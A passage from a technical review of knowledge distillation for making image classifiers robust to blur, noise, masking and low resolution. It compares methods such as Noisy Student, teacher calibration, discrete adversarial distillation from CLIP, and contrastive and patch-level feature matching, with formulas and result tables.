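The gains on difficult images were much larger. Noisy Student reduced mean corruption error on ImageNet-C to 28.3, from 42.5 for the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone at the same input size. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 83.7%. But the student was trained on far more images than the baseline, so these figures don't show how much the clean teacher contributed. Its training distortions also included changes in brightness, contrast and sharpness, which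 overlap slightly with the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

A smaller experiment, with an EfficientNet-B5 as both teacher and student, separates the effects better. Training on labels alone gave 84.0%. Adding the 130 million unlabelled images gave 85.1% with a clean teacher and a noisy student, 84.4% when both were noisy, and 84.3% when neither was. Most of the gain therefore depended on adding noise to the student but not the teacher. Without noise, a student that already matches its teacher learns nothing from the unlabelled images, because the gradient is zero.

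Noisy Student is only a partial precedent for distilling a frozen foundation model, which remains the teacher throughout. Xie and colleagues keep the teacher's weights fixed within a round, but then use the trained student as the next round's teacher.

### When the student is too confident

A teacher given a sharp photograph may assign a 99% probability to "heron" because the shape of the bill is visible. A student given a thumbnail of the same photograph is trained to match that 99%, even though the bill is no longer visible. Čuk, Senge and colleagues (2023), in *Teacher Network Calibration Improves Cross-Quality Knowledge Distillation*, found that this mismatch can make distillation worse than training on labels.

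The teacher was a ResNet-50 with 224-pixel inputs and 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet. The students were ResNet-18 networks trained from random weights for 20 passes on images between 28 and 168 pixels wide, with half the loss on labels. Distillation gave higher accuracy than training on labels alone at 112 pixels and above, but lower accuracy at smaller sizes. At 168 pixels, the advantage was almost two percentage points, and the distilled student came within about a point of a label-trained network with full-size inputs.

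To see why, Čuk and colleagues measured calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $b$. The distilled students' calibration was worst at 56 pixels, where their probabilities were also much more concentrated on a single class than those of the label-trained network. They were overconfident. Raising the temperature from 10 to 20 improved both accuracy and calibration below 112 pixels, and made no difference to accuracy above it.

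In theory, the loss should keep the student from copying the teacher's confidence, because the best student outputs the teacher's class probabilities averaged over all the clean images that could have produced a given degraded one. But each degraded image in the training set is paired with only one original. The student learns the average only if it treats similar degraded images alike, and a student that partly memorises its training images can still copy the teacher's confidence.

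It's less obvious why a higher temperature helps, because the temperature applies to both networks. A student that matched its teacher exactly at a temperature of 20 would have the same logits as the teacher, apart from an added constant, and so the same confidence at a temperature of 1. The temperature affects the ideal student only where the student can't match the teacher.

For example, a teacher with 1,000 classes might give either heron or stork a probability of 99%, depending on the clean image, and spread the remaining 1% evenly over the other 999 classes. If a thumbnail is equally likely to come from either bird, the right answer is 49.5% for each. An ideal student gives this answer if it trains at a temperature of 1, but it gives each bird 38% if it trains at 10, and 29% at 20. If heron is nine times as likely as stork, the right answer for heron is 89%, but the ideal student gives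 about 98% at either of the higher temperatures.

A higher temperature lowers confidence when several classes are about equally plausible, as they often must be in a very small image. This can offset overconfidence from other causes, but it doesn't produce the right confidence in general. Čuk and colleagues' published loss has no $T^2$ factor. If their code omits it too, doubling the temperature in their experiment also weakened the teacher's term about fourfold and gave the labels more influence on training.

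Calibration seems to matter even without degraded inputs. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) distilled 17 teachers into each of two small classifiers. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, while the teacher's own accuracy accounted for only 68% and 56%. A correlation across 17 teachers doesn't establish that calibration is the cause, but softening the teacher's probabilities also improved ordinary distillation by 0.1 to 1.0 points across six pairs of similar networks. The paper's explanation is that an overconfident teacher's probabilities are nearly the same as a bare label, so the student can learn little extra from them.

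Calibrating the teacher on clean images isn't enough when the student sees degraded inputs. A teacher can be right 99% of the time when it is 99% sure of a sharp photograph, and still be a poor guide to how sure the student should be when it sees only a thumbnail of that photograph.

A single temperature also treats every image alike. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the uncertain teacher*, adjust the targets one example at a time, using text classifiers. They first fine-tune the teacher to be less certain about difficult examples. Then, where its top class $k$ is wrong and the correct class is $y$, they move some probability from $k$ to $y$:

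$$\delta = \min\{\eta\, p_k,\; m\,(p_k - p_y)\}.$$

With their settings of $\eta = 0.5$ and $m = 0.7$, if the teacher gave stork 70% and heron 20% for a picture of a heron, the target would become 35% stork and 55% heron, with the other classes unchanged. Across five text datasets, their smaller student averaged 92.5%, compared with 88.2% for ordinary distillation. For a larger student, the figures were 94.3% and 93.3%. A frozen teacher rules out fine-tuning the teacher but still allows changing the target, which needs labels. Neither step accounts for how badly the student's input is degraded.

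*ADC-RANet* (2026) reduces the difference between the inputs instead. It trains an image classifier with several outputs, each using a higher resolution than the last. Each output learns from the next one up rather than from the best, and the highest-resolution output learns only from labels. The reasoning is that neighbouring resolutions differ less in what they show, so the targets are easier to match. This fits Čuk and colleagues' results, where distillation failed only when the student's image was less than half as wide as the teacher's.

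### Which image should the teacher see?

Beyer and colleagues advise giving the teacher and student identical inputs, which, taken literally, would rule out everything in this section so far. One arrangement that did worse in their comparison gave the teacher a fixed central crop and the student random crops, a setup they describe as similar to Noisy Student.

This reasoning depends on the purpose of distillation. In compression, the student should behave exactly like the teacher, so the teacher's response to any image is a correct example, however strange the image. In one experiment, a student learned to recognise pet breeds using only photographs of food, which the teacher had labelled with breeds. The student then identified the correct breed in roughly 30% of real pet photographs.

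*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends this idea by deliberately giving a small convolutional teacher heavily distorted images, which it often misclassifies. The student, a vision transformer, benefits because it learns the convolutional network's general tendencies, including its mistakes.

The student needs to improve on the teacher's response to degraded images. A student that perfectly copied CLIP's responses to very noisy images would only reach the 7.7% accuracy that Ravula and colleagues measured for CLIP.

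One of Beyer and colleagues' own experiments settles most of the conflict. Both networks received the same crop, the teacher at 224 pixels and the student at 160. The student's accuracy rose from 78.17% after 300 passes through ImageNet to 79.61% after 1,200 and 80.49% after 9,600. The best published result at 160 pixels had been 78.8%. A student with 224-pixel images reached 82.31%, so the lower resolution reduced accuracy by 1.8 points, but distillation still worked despite the difference between the inputs. A teacher with 384-pixel images and a student with 224-pixel ones did slightly better than the pair that both used 224 pixels at every training length, and reached 82.64%.

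In both experiments, the teacher and student saw the same part of the scene, and only the image quality differed. If they are given separate crops, the student's targets can include things outside its own image.

Su and Maji's experiment with bird photographs shows that the teacher's and student's views don't have to line up exactly when the student matches class probabilities. The teacher saw a close crop and the student saw the whole photograph, but the bird was always somewhere in the student's image, and its species doesn't depend on its position. A method that matches features patch by patch needs the two views to align more closely.

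This also helps explain why precomputed targets worked for Noisy Student but not for Beyer and colleagues. Noisy Student used 130 million images, and Xie and colleagues saw no sign that the student was overfitting them. Beyer and colleagues used ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, and their longest runs went through it 9,600 times.

An audio experiment gives some further evidence for the same-view rule. In *CED*, Dinkel, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models to recognise sounds such as running water or a crying baby, and altered the recordings by shifting them in time, masking parts of them and blending pairs of clips. On a scale where 100 is perfect, their largest model scored 37.9 with unaltered recordings, 37.1 when they altered only the student's input, 39.0 when they altered only the teacher's, and 44.0 when they gave both the same altered recording. The three smaller models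 showed much the same pattern.

Dinkel and colleagues tested on ordinary recordings, though, so they measured how well this prevents overfitting, not how well the student performs on degraded recordings. Some of their alterations also change the correct answer. For example, if one network receives two blended clips and the other receives only one, the inputs are not the same scene at different qualities.

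They also found a way to combine precomputed targets with identical views using little storage. For each altered recording, they store the teacher's 20 highest scores and the random seed that produced the alteration, which together take about 84 bytes. During training, the seed recreates the same altered recording for the student. The same method would work for crops, since the seed stored with each target could reproduce the teacher's crop, and the trainer could then add any amount of noise or blur.

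### Discrete adversarial distillation

The teachers so far have mostly been ordinary classifiers. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a frozen CLIP model as its teacher, with CLIP's zero-shot similarity scores as the logits.

For their first result, they trained students only on clean ImageNet images, using labels and ordinary distillation with a temperature of 4. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.8% on ImageNet, from 24.1% to 32.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, and from 36.1% to 47.0% on ImageNet-Rendition, which includes other artistic depictions. Its corruption error fell from 76.7 to 69.0. CLIP's probabilities for ordinary photographs evidently contain information about which features of an object survive a change of style.

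Distillation also improved a larger student, ViT-B/16, on drawings and artistic images, but raised its corruption error from 54.5 to 61.5. The student's original training, which used strong augmentation, had made it more robust to corruption than its teacher, CLIP, whose error was 60.2. Distillation brought the student's error close to CLIP's.

To transfer more of CLIP's robustness, Zhou and colleagues add altered images, in a method they call discrete adversarial distillation:

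1. Take a labelled ImageNet photograph $x$ and compute a small change that makes CLIP less likely to give the correct label. Call the result $x'$.
2. Pass $x'$ through a VQGAN, a network that rebuilds an image from a fixed vocabulary of visual elements. This turns the almost invisible change into a visible change of texture or shape. Call the rebuilt image $Q(x')$.
3. Keep the image only if CLIP still gives it the correct label.
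4. Train the student on both the originals and the altered images, with CLIP's probabilities as targets for each.

With $\theta$ for the student and $\phi$ for CLIP, the loss is

$$\ell_1(\theta(x), y) + \ell_2(\theta(x), \phi(x)) + \ell_2\big(\theta(Q(x')), \phi(Q(x'))\big),$$

where $\ell_1$ is the label loss and $\ell_2$ the KL divergence. The altered images don't get a label loss, because the alteration might have made the label wrong or misleading. Since CLIP is frozen, its altered images stay useful throughout training, and Zhou and colleagues generate them only once. They put the training cost at twice that of ordinary training, compared with 11 times for standard adversarial training, which computes new altered images at every step.

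Here the teacher sees the altered image, whereas in the usual degraded-input setup the student sees the altered image and the teacher sees the original. Zhou and colleagues also tested the usual setup on the same altered images, using an older loss called ARD. All students in this table are ViT-B/16, and higher is better in every column except corruption error.

| Training | ImageNet | Sketch | Rendition | Corruption error |
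|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and standard augmentation | 79.9% | 29.2% | 39.5% | 54.5 |
| The same, plus the student's own adversarial images (DAT) | 81.5% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 44.7 |
| CLIP, clean images only | 78.6% | 34.7% | 51.5% | 61.5 |
| CLIP sees the original, student sees the altered image (ARD) | 80.1% | 38.6% | 55.6% | 52.1 |
| Both see the altered image (discrete adversarial distillation) | 79.6% | 46.1% | 65.1% | 53.2 |
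| CLIP itself | 79.9% | 61.6% | 87.7% | 60.2 |

Discrete adversarial distillation beat the earlier DAT method by 11.3 points on Sketch and 17.8 on Rendition, though the paper's introduction lists these gains under the wrong datasets. A ResNet-50 student reached 35.8% on Sketch and 51.6% on Rendition. But DAT, which uses no teacher, did far better on corruptions, the test closest to blurred or noisy input. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak result to CLIP, which was trained on many drawings and paintings but handles synthetic damage less well.

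The two rows with altered images help show which image the teacher should see. A teacher that saw the altered image was much better for drawings and artistic images, while a teacher that saw the original was slightly better for corruptions and ordinary photographs. The comparison is imperfect because discrete adversarial distillation also matches CLIP on the original images, which ARD doesn't. The difference still makes sense, because CLIP's prediction for the altered image may be more informative when the alteration changes how an object looks, while its prediction for the original is better when the alteration only removes detail.

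The rule in step 3 protects the student from altered images that no longer show the right object. It also removes every image that CLIP misclassifies, so the student gets no help where its teacher is weak. Noisy Student's confidence threshold similarly removes images that a small classifier labels with low confidence. Because the rule in step 3 depends on labels, using it on unlabelled photographs requires a substitute for the labels.

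Both the images and CLIP's answers contributed to the result. When Zhou and colleagues used the altered images as ordinary labelled training data, the student reached 36.9% on Sketch and 51.7% on Rendition. When they kept the distillation but passed unperturbed images through the VQGAN, it reached 34.9% and 49.3%. Searching for images that are difficult for CLIP was therefore essential. (How to choose or learn such alterations is a larger subject.)

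Zhou and colleagues also argue from theory that altered images from a broadly trained teacher should help more than those from the student. They start from an upper bound on the error on new images, which is the sum of the error on the training images, a distance between the two kinds of image, and a term that shrinks with more data. Altered images that lie closer to the test images should then reduce the bound. But their final lemma only limits how much two sets of altered images can differ in this distance. It doesn't prove which set is closer, so the evidence for their claim comes mainly from the experiments.

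### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, change which images to look for. Discrete adversarial distillation looks for images that are difficult for the teacher. Their method, ConfiG, looks for images that the teacher finds easy and the student finds difficult. It adjusts the output of an image generator to minimise

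$$f(x')_y^2 + \big(1 - t(x')_y\big)^2,$$

where $f(x')_y$ and $t(x')_y$ are the probabilities that the student and teacher give the intended class $y$.

One of their tests shows why such images are needed. They distilled a student to tell men from women using only photographs of young blond women and older men who weren't blond. On a test set with every combination of age and hair colour, the student and teacher disagreed on 2,351 images, 96% of which came from groups missing from the training set. The student did not inherit the teacher's robustness because it could match the teacher on the training images while still relying on hair colour. Generated images improved accuracy on the worst-affected groups. The same problem can arise with damaged images if a student is trained only on blurred ones and then given noisy ones.

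Other work combines several teachers. *Enriching Knowledge Distillation with Cross-Modal Teacher Fusion* (2025) takes a weighted average of CLIP's logits and those of a conventional classifier, and uses the ordinary temperature-scaled loss. In *The Professor*, Algadhi, Alzuhair and colleagues (2026) combine a CLIP model adapted to each dataset with an unadapted EVA-CLIP, whose logits they compute in advance. The student trains on unlabelled images. Adding the second teacher raised their score, which balances accuracy on familiar and new classes, by only 0.16 points on Caltech-101 (everyday objects) and 0.62 on a set of human actions, but by 5.78 on EuroSAT (satellite images). A second teacher seems worth adding mainly when the images are unlike those the first handles well.

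*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) trains a compact image model for small devices, using frozen language features as the teacher. Descriptions of the signs provide fixed targets, so the car doesn't have to run a language model.

But a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. *Simple yet Effective Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation from Vision-Language Models via Dual-Head Optimization* (2025) reports that distilled students beat zero-shot models on ImageNet-Sketch and on a newer collection of ordinary photographs, but did worse on ImageNet-Rendition and ImageNet-A. Zhou and colleagues' students improved on Rendition, but they started without CLIP's broad training. The ViT-B/16 student here was already a CLIP model, so distillation could reduce the robustness it started with. The student stayed more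 robust with a ViT-L/14 teacher from the same CLIP family than with a larger ViT-H/14 teacher trained on different data, although the larger teacher was more accurate on both ImageNet-Rendition and ImageNet-A.

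## Matching the teacher's internal features

Class probabilities are useful as targets only if the teacher and student share a list of classes. Matching features doesn't require such a list, and the student can be trained before anyone decides what it will be used for.

Features also contain more information than class scores. A classifier usually computes its logits $v$ from its last feature vector $f$ with a single linear layer, $v = Wf + b$. Two networks that share this layer produce equal logits whenever their features are equal, but they can also do so when their features differ. If $f$ has 768 entries and there are 100 classes, $f$ can change in at least 668 independent directions without affecting any logit. Those directions may encode the heron's pose or the number of birds, which a later task might need. Patch vectors add far more, since the 196 patch vectors of a base-size vision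 transformer contain 150,528 numbers in total, as many as a 224×224 colour image.

Pathak and colleagues improved models on low-resolution images by matching features, which left the models able to compare images with any class name. They generated 30 synthetic images for each of 7,000 captions and shrank them. They then used a contrastive loss to train vectors added to the model, so that its features for the small images matched the frozen model's features for the full-size versions. On the 15 test datasets, none of which were used in training, EVA-CLIP's average accuracy at 16 pixels rose from 28.1% to 31.3%, and that of MetaCLIP, a similar model, rose from 23.4% to 30.2%. Accuracy on full-size images fell by 0.6 and 1.5 points, respectively. A variant that used the captions as class labels did about as well, so the extra information in the features made little difference here.

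More detailed targets can also be harder to match. Tian, Xu and Li (2025), in *Distillation Dynamics*, distilled an ImageNet classifier into a much smaller vision transformer, with both networks seeing ordinary images. Matching class probabilities alone gave 76.99% accuracy. Adding a feature loss gave between 76.48% and 77.08% across ten settings. With longer training, matching the last layer reduced accuracy from 78.07% to 77.59%. Tian and colleagues think the teacher's later layers spread information across more channels than the small student has. Their analysis of the teacher's layers uses only 32 images, but the accuracy figures are a good reason not to assume that features always make better targets. A student that starts as an equal-sized copy of its teacher avoids this shortage of channels.

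### Contrastive inversion

Ravula and colleagues made two copies of CLIP's ResNet-101, a convolutional network, and trained one, the student, to reproduce the other's features from distorted images. They trained it on ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes, making 25 passes through the 126,689 images in batches of 256. Counting repeats, the student saw about 3.2 million images, under 1% of the number of image-text pairs used to train CLIP.

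The gradient of their contrastive loss shows how its pull and push combine. With $s_i$ for the student's vector for distorted image $i$ and $r_j$ for the teacher's vector for clean image $j$, the gradient for one image with respect to $s_i$ is

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(r_i - \sum_j w_{ij}\,r_j\Big), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\langle s_i, r_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\langle s_i, r_k\rangle/\tau)}.$$

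A training step therefore moves the student's vector towards the target and away from a weighted average of all the teacher's vectors in the batch. The weights rise steeply with similarity to the student's vector. At the temperature used here, $\tau = 0.1$, a clean image whose vector has an inner product of 0.8 with the student's gets about 20 times the weight of one at 0.5. The push is therefore strongest away from the images that the student is most likely to confuse with the right one. Some of these will be of the same class as the right one, since a batch of 256 contains on average two or three other images of any given image's class. Without labels, the loss pushes the student's vector away from them too.

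After distillation, Ravula and colleagues trained a linear probe on the student's features for labelled, distorted images. For comparison, they took a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's labels and retrained all its layers on the same kind of labelled, distorted images. They trained separate networks for each of eight distortions. Noise and blur levels are standard deviations, measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 for noise and in pixels for blur.

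| Distortion | CLIP without distillation | Supervised network | Student, 10% of labels | Student, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pixels masked | 41.3% | 77.5% | 82.2% | 85.9% |
| 75% masked | 24.0% | 75.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| 90% masked | 14.5% | 74.1% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| Noise, 0.1 | 75.2% | 82.2% | 81.0% | 84.5% |
| Noise, 0.3 | 25.1% | 75.8% | 78.2% | 81.3% |
| Noise, 0.5 | 7.7% | 71.4% | 73.1% | 76.2% |
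| Blur, 5 | 51.2% | 76.4% | 80.9% | 83.2% |
| Blur, 9 | 22.3% | 68.9% | 74.8% | 77.8% |

The student beat the supervised network on all eight distortions, by 2.2 to 8.9 points. With 90% of the pixels masked, the student reached 82.96% and the supervised network 74.12%. When the student's linear classifier was trained on only a tenth of the labels, it still beat the supervised network on seven of the eight distortions.

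These gains don't all come from distillation. The student learned from CLIP, whereas the supervised network learned only from ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled images. Ravula and colleagues call access to CLIP's features their method's main advantage. A fairer comparison would have included CLIP's own network, retrained directly on labelled distorted images.

Another of their experiments measures more directly how close the student gets to its teacher. They trained a linear classifier on the teacher's features for clean images, then applied it unchanged to the student's features for distorted images. It classified between 70.5% and 80.1% of them correctly, depending on the distortion, which is 4.7 to 7.6 points below a classifier trained on the student's own features. With 90% masking it reached 78.1%, better than the supervised network, although the classifier had never trained on a distorted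 image. Someone who already has a classifier built on CLIP could apparently keep using it with the student, with a moderate loss of accuracy.

Denoising the images before classifying them worked much less well. A classifier trained on clean images had accuracies of 73.5%, 56.5% and 27.6% at the three noise levels when the images were denoised with non-local means, an old method that averages similar parts of an image. A modern denoiser would probably do better.

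### New classes and chest X-rays

Distillation used no labels, so the student's features might also suit other tasks. Ravula and colleagues tested this with students trained on a range of severities, either 50% to 95% masking or noise between 0.1 and 0.3. They froze each network and trained a new linear classifier for each of five datasets, distorting the images in the same way.

| Dataset | Masking: supervised | Masking: student | Noise: supervised | Noise: student |
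|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 79.8% | 80.9% | 76.5% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 55.1% | 58.6% | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 81.1% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 86.3% |
| 100 other ImageNet classes | 67.5% | 80.1% | 69.5% | 78.7% |
| Chest X-rays (healthy or COVID pneumonia) | 82.1% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 79.7% |

The largest gains, 12.6 and 9.2 points, were on 100 ImageNet classes that neither network had seen during training on distorted images. The supervised network had an advantage because its original training included labels for these classes, but it seems to have lost much of what it had learned about them when it was retrained on the first 100. Training on labels reinforces only the features that help separate the labelled classes, so the network can discard the rest, whereas a student trained to copy CLIP's features has to keep them.

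Ravula and colleagues also tested the networks on distorted images from five classes outside the original 100, checking whether they chose a sensible substitute, such as American Staffordshire terrier for a French bulldog. The student trained on masked images did better than the supervised network at every level of masking. The student was slightly worse under light noise, but its accuracy fell much more slowly as the noise increased.

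The X-ray results are less encouraging. Under noise, the student was 3.8 points worse than the supervised network. Under masking it was 1.9 points better, but the two networks tie at 0.918 on area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold between healthy and ill. On that measure the student is still worse under noise, scoring 0.896 to the supervised network's 0.927. There were only 624 test images. There was also no test of CLIP on clean X-rays, so it's hard to tell whether distillation failed or the teacher's features were poorly suited to the task.

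### Squared error or a contrastive loss?

The pull alone is equivalent to squared error, so comparing squared error with losses that include the push shows what the push contributes. Ravula and colleagues compared several losses, training students on 50% to 95% masking and testing them on 90% to 99%. Squared error did worst. It made little difference whether the push was away from the teacher's vectors for other images, the student's, or both. The test covers only one kind of distortion, mostly at levels more severe than in training.

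One possible reason has to do with what the teacher's vectors have in common. Let $a$ be the average of all the teacher's vectors, and write each one as $r_j = a + b_j$. Then

$$\frac{\exp(\langle s, a+b_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\langle s, a+b_j\rangle/\tau)} = \frac{\exp(\langle s, b_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\langle s, b_j\rangle/\tau)}.$$

The shared part $a$ cancels in the contrastive loss, so the student gains nothing by reproducing it. Under squared error, reproducing $a$ is the student's safest choice when the image is barely legible.

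For example, suppose the shared part makes up half of each teacher vector's squared length, and the individual parts are roughly at right angles. A badly damaged image could have come from any of 50 photographs. Averaging their vectors leaves the shared part's squared length at 0.5 but shrinks the individual part's to $0.5/50 = 0.01$. After rescaling to length 1, the shared part accounts for 98% of the squared length. Two damaged images with no candidate photographs in common would therefore get nearly identical vectors, with an inner product of 0.98, compared with close to zero under the contrastive loss. A linear classifier could in principle amplify the remaining 2%, but that is harder to learn from a limited number of noisy examples.

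Ordinary CLIP has a similar problem, since its vectors for different images become more alike as corruption gets worse. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, measured this on small photographs under 75 combinations of corruption and severity, plus the clean originals. Across the 76 settings, the spread between classes had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. In their simplified mathematical model, the spread between two classes is

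$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d_{\mathrm{irr}} + s^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + s^2 d_{\mathrm{noise}}},$$

where $\mu$ is the part of the vector that indicates the class, $d_{\mathrm{irr}}$ the amount of irrelevant content, $\delta$ a signature that the corruption leaves on every image, $d_{\mathrm{noise}}$ the amount of random noise, and $s$ the severity. Because CLIP's vectors have a fixed length, anything that encodes the corruption leaves less room for the class. A loss that pushes different images apart works against this, though Bao and colleagues studied adjustments made to CLIP at test time and not distillation.

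*CLIP-KD* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2023) provides contrary evidence from compression. It distilled a CLIP model into a smaller one and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. The student reached 30.6% without distillation, 34.2% when it also matched the teacher's image and text vectors by squared error, and 33.1% with a contrastive loss between its vectors and the teacher's. Masking parts of the student's images while the teacher received the whole image, again with squared error, gave 34.1%. Masking therefore made almost no difference to accuracy on clean images, but the paper didn't test whether it made the student better at recognising masked ones.

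These results conflict less than they seem to. In CLIP-KD, squared error pulled the student's features toward the teacher's, but every student also trained with CLIP's ordinary loss, which pushes each image away from the captions of other images. Adding the contrastive distillation loss to squared error raised accuracy a little further, to 34.6%. Squared error may work well as long as something else in training keeps different images apart.

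Some methods match the relationships between vectors instead of the vectors themselves. Applying the same rotation to every teacher vector would leave the inner products between them unchanged, but could make the squared error against an unrotated student large. Two networks trained separately may differ in roughly this way. *MLLMCLIP* (2026) therefore transfers features between different architectures mainly with a relational loss, which compares the teacher's table of similarities between examples with the student's. *CLIP-RD* (2026) adds relational terms to squared error, and *Recursive CLIP* (2026) describes both kinds of loss for distilling CLIP.

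A student that starts as a copy of its teacher already uses the same feature coordinates, so a relational loss is less necessary. Keeping those coordinates also means that classifiers trained on the teacher's features work on the student, and that its features can be compared with CLIP's text vectors. Rotating the student's features would prevent both, even though it would preserve the similarities between images.

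### Patches and attention

Alexis and colleagues match the teacher's features in more detail, but with a simpler loss. Both networks start as DINO ViT-B/16, a base-size vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. Its vector for the whole image is called the class token. In outline, the loss is

$$\lVert c_S - c_T\rVert^2 + \lambda_p\,\frac{1}{196}\sum_{p=1}^{196}\lVert h_{S,p} - h_{T,p}\rVert^2 + \lambda_a\,\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathrm{KL}(a_{T,r}\,\Vert\,a_{S,r}).$$

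Here $c$ is the class token, $h_p$ is the vector for patch $p$, and $a_r$ is one of $R$ sets of attention weights, with $S$ for the student and $T$ for the teacher. The constants $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_a$ weight the patch and attention terms, and the loss has no push term. Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, like class probabilities, so KL divergence is a natural way to compare them.

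Training takes little compute by the standards of foundation models. The student trains on about as many images as in contrastive inversion, and the teacher only runs forward passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so running the teacher adds about a third to the compute needed to train the student alone.

The patch term compares the student's patch 57 with the teacher's patch 57, which makes sense only if both show the same part of the scene. If the student's crop is shifted by 16 pixels, every patch is off by one, and the student is trained to give a patch of water the features of the heron's leg beside it. If the shift varies at random and the student can't detect it, its best output is an average over neighbouring patches, which blurs the boundaries between objects. Flipping only one of the images is even worse. The class token is much less sensitive,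 because the image still shows a heron after a small shift.

Noise, blur and masking do not move the image content, so the patches align if both networks receive the same crop. The elastic warping in Su and Maji's experiments does move it, so this patch term would not work unless the grid of teacher features were warped in the same way. Patches would also be misaligned between two photographs of a street taken on different days.

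*Ditch the Denoiser* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also gives the teacher and student the same crops and flips, so that their features align in both the image-level and patch-level loss terms. The method is for fields where clean images don't exist, so the frozen teacher sees images cleaned by a denoising program, while the student sees the noisy originals. On ImageNet-100 with extreme noise, adding this teacher to the paper's training procedure raised linear-probe accuracy from 47.9% to 54.6%. The gain shrank with longer training, to 2.9 points after 500 passes through the data and 0.6 after 1,000, so much of the teacher's benefit was faster training.

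Lu and colleagues' student also learns from a second teacher, whose weights change during training. They found that the frozen teacher helped only if both teachers came from the same training run. A frozen teacher trained separately on the same denoised images didn't help, presumably because its features used different coordinates from the second teacher's, which gave the student two incompatible targets.

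Relational losses can also be applied to patches. While training DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues matched the student's similarities between patches within an image to those of a teacher that received the image at twice the resolution. They shrank the teacher's feature grid to the student's size, which kept the smoother, more consistent patch features from the higher resolution. The student's patch vectors can change as long as their similarities match the teacher's. The patches still have to line up, because the loss compares the similarity of patches 57 and 58 in one network with that of the same two patches in the other.

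### What the patch and attention terms add

Alexis and colleagues compared their student with contrastive inversion and with a supervised DINO model that had the same architecture and starting weights as their student but was trained only on labelled distorted images. They fine-tuned the students on labelled distorted images after distillation, which probably explains why contrastive inversion scored 0.9 to 2.3 points higher than in its original paper.

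| Distortion | Contrastive inversion (CLIP) | Supervised (DINO) | Multi-level distillation (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% masked | 86.3% | 82.9% | 85.4% |
| 90% masked | 83.9% | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| Noise, 0.3 | 83.0% | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| Noise, 0.5 | 77.5% | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Blur, 5 | 84.7% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Blur, 9 | 78.7% | 80.1% | 83.9% |

The comparison with the supervised model is more informative, since the two models differ mainly in distillation. Distillation added 1.3 to 3.9 points, considerably less than the gains Ravula and colleagues reported over a supervised network with weaker pretraining. Distillation helped more with the more severe version of each distortion and when labels were scarce. With 5% to 10% of the labels, the student came close to a supervised model trained on all of them.

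The comparison with contrastive inversion changes the architecture, the pretraining and the loss at once. The supervised DINO model, which had no teacher, also beat contrastive inversion on all four noise and blur tests, so much of the difference seems to come from the starting network. DINO had also been pretrained, without labels, on ImageNet, which includes the ImageNet-100 images. Alexis and colleagues suggest that DINO's features make better targets than CLIP's because they preserve more of an image's visual structure, which may be true. Training DINO with the contrastive loss, or the CLIP network with squared error, would separate these effects.

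Their own ablation, in which they removed parts of the loss, holds the network constant.

| Parts of the loss | 90% masked | Noise, 0.5 | Blur, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token only | 81.21% | 84.05% | 83.56% |
| Class token and patches | 81.85% | 84.44% | 83.74% |
| Class token and attention | 81.39% | 83.93% | 83.82% |
| All three | 81.94% | 84.64% | 83.94% |

Plain squared error on the class token produced 72% to 90% of the improvement over the supervised model. The patch and attention terms together added 0.4 to 0.7 points, and the attention term without the patch term made the result slightly worse under noise. Redrawing the random masks or noise on the test images changes these scores by 0.2 to 0.4 points, and the reported margins don't include variation between training runs, so the ranking of the smaller variants could easily change.

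Patches helped most with masking and least with blur, perhaps because blur does less damage to patch vectors. *Align & Invert* found that similarities between individual patches stayed high under blur, although it measured them in the newer DINOv2. Classification is also an undemanding test of patch features, because it depends on what is in the image but not where. A task that depends on location could show a larger benefit.

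The attention term may have effects that accuracy doesn't capture. In the examples Alexis and colleagues show, the student's attention stays on the object even in heavily distorted images, while the supervised model's attention is mostly scattered. But a few images are weak evidence, and the ablation suggests the student can classify nearly as well without matching attention.

Alexis and colleagues also fine-tuned their students on five other datasets, distorted in the same way, and the gains were much larger on some of them. The multi-level student scored highest on every dataset and distortion. On STL-10 with 90% masking, it reached 91.0%, compared with 69.5% for the supervised model and 86.9% for contrastive inversion. On blurred aerial photographs, it reached 86.0%, the supervised model 84.7% and contrastive inversion 74.6%.

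The hardest of these collections was CAMELYON17, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue. The task is to tell whether a sample contains a tumour, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| CAMELYON17 | Contrastive inversion | Supervised | Multi-level distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% masked | 55.8% | 56.2% | 76.0% |
| Noise, 0.5 | 62.3% | 55.9% | 65.2% |
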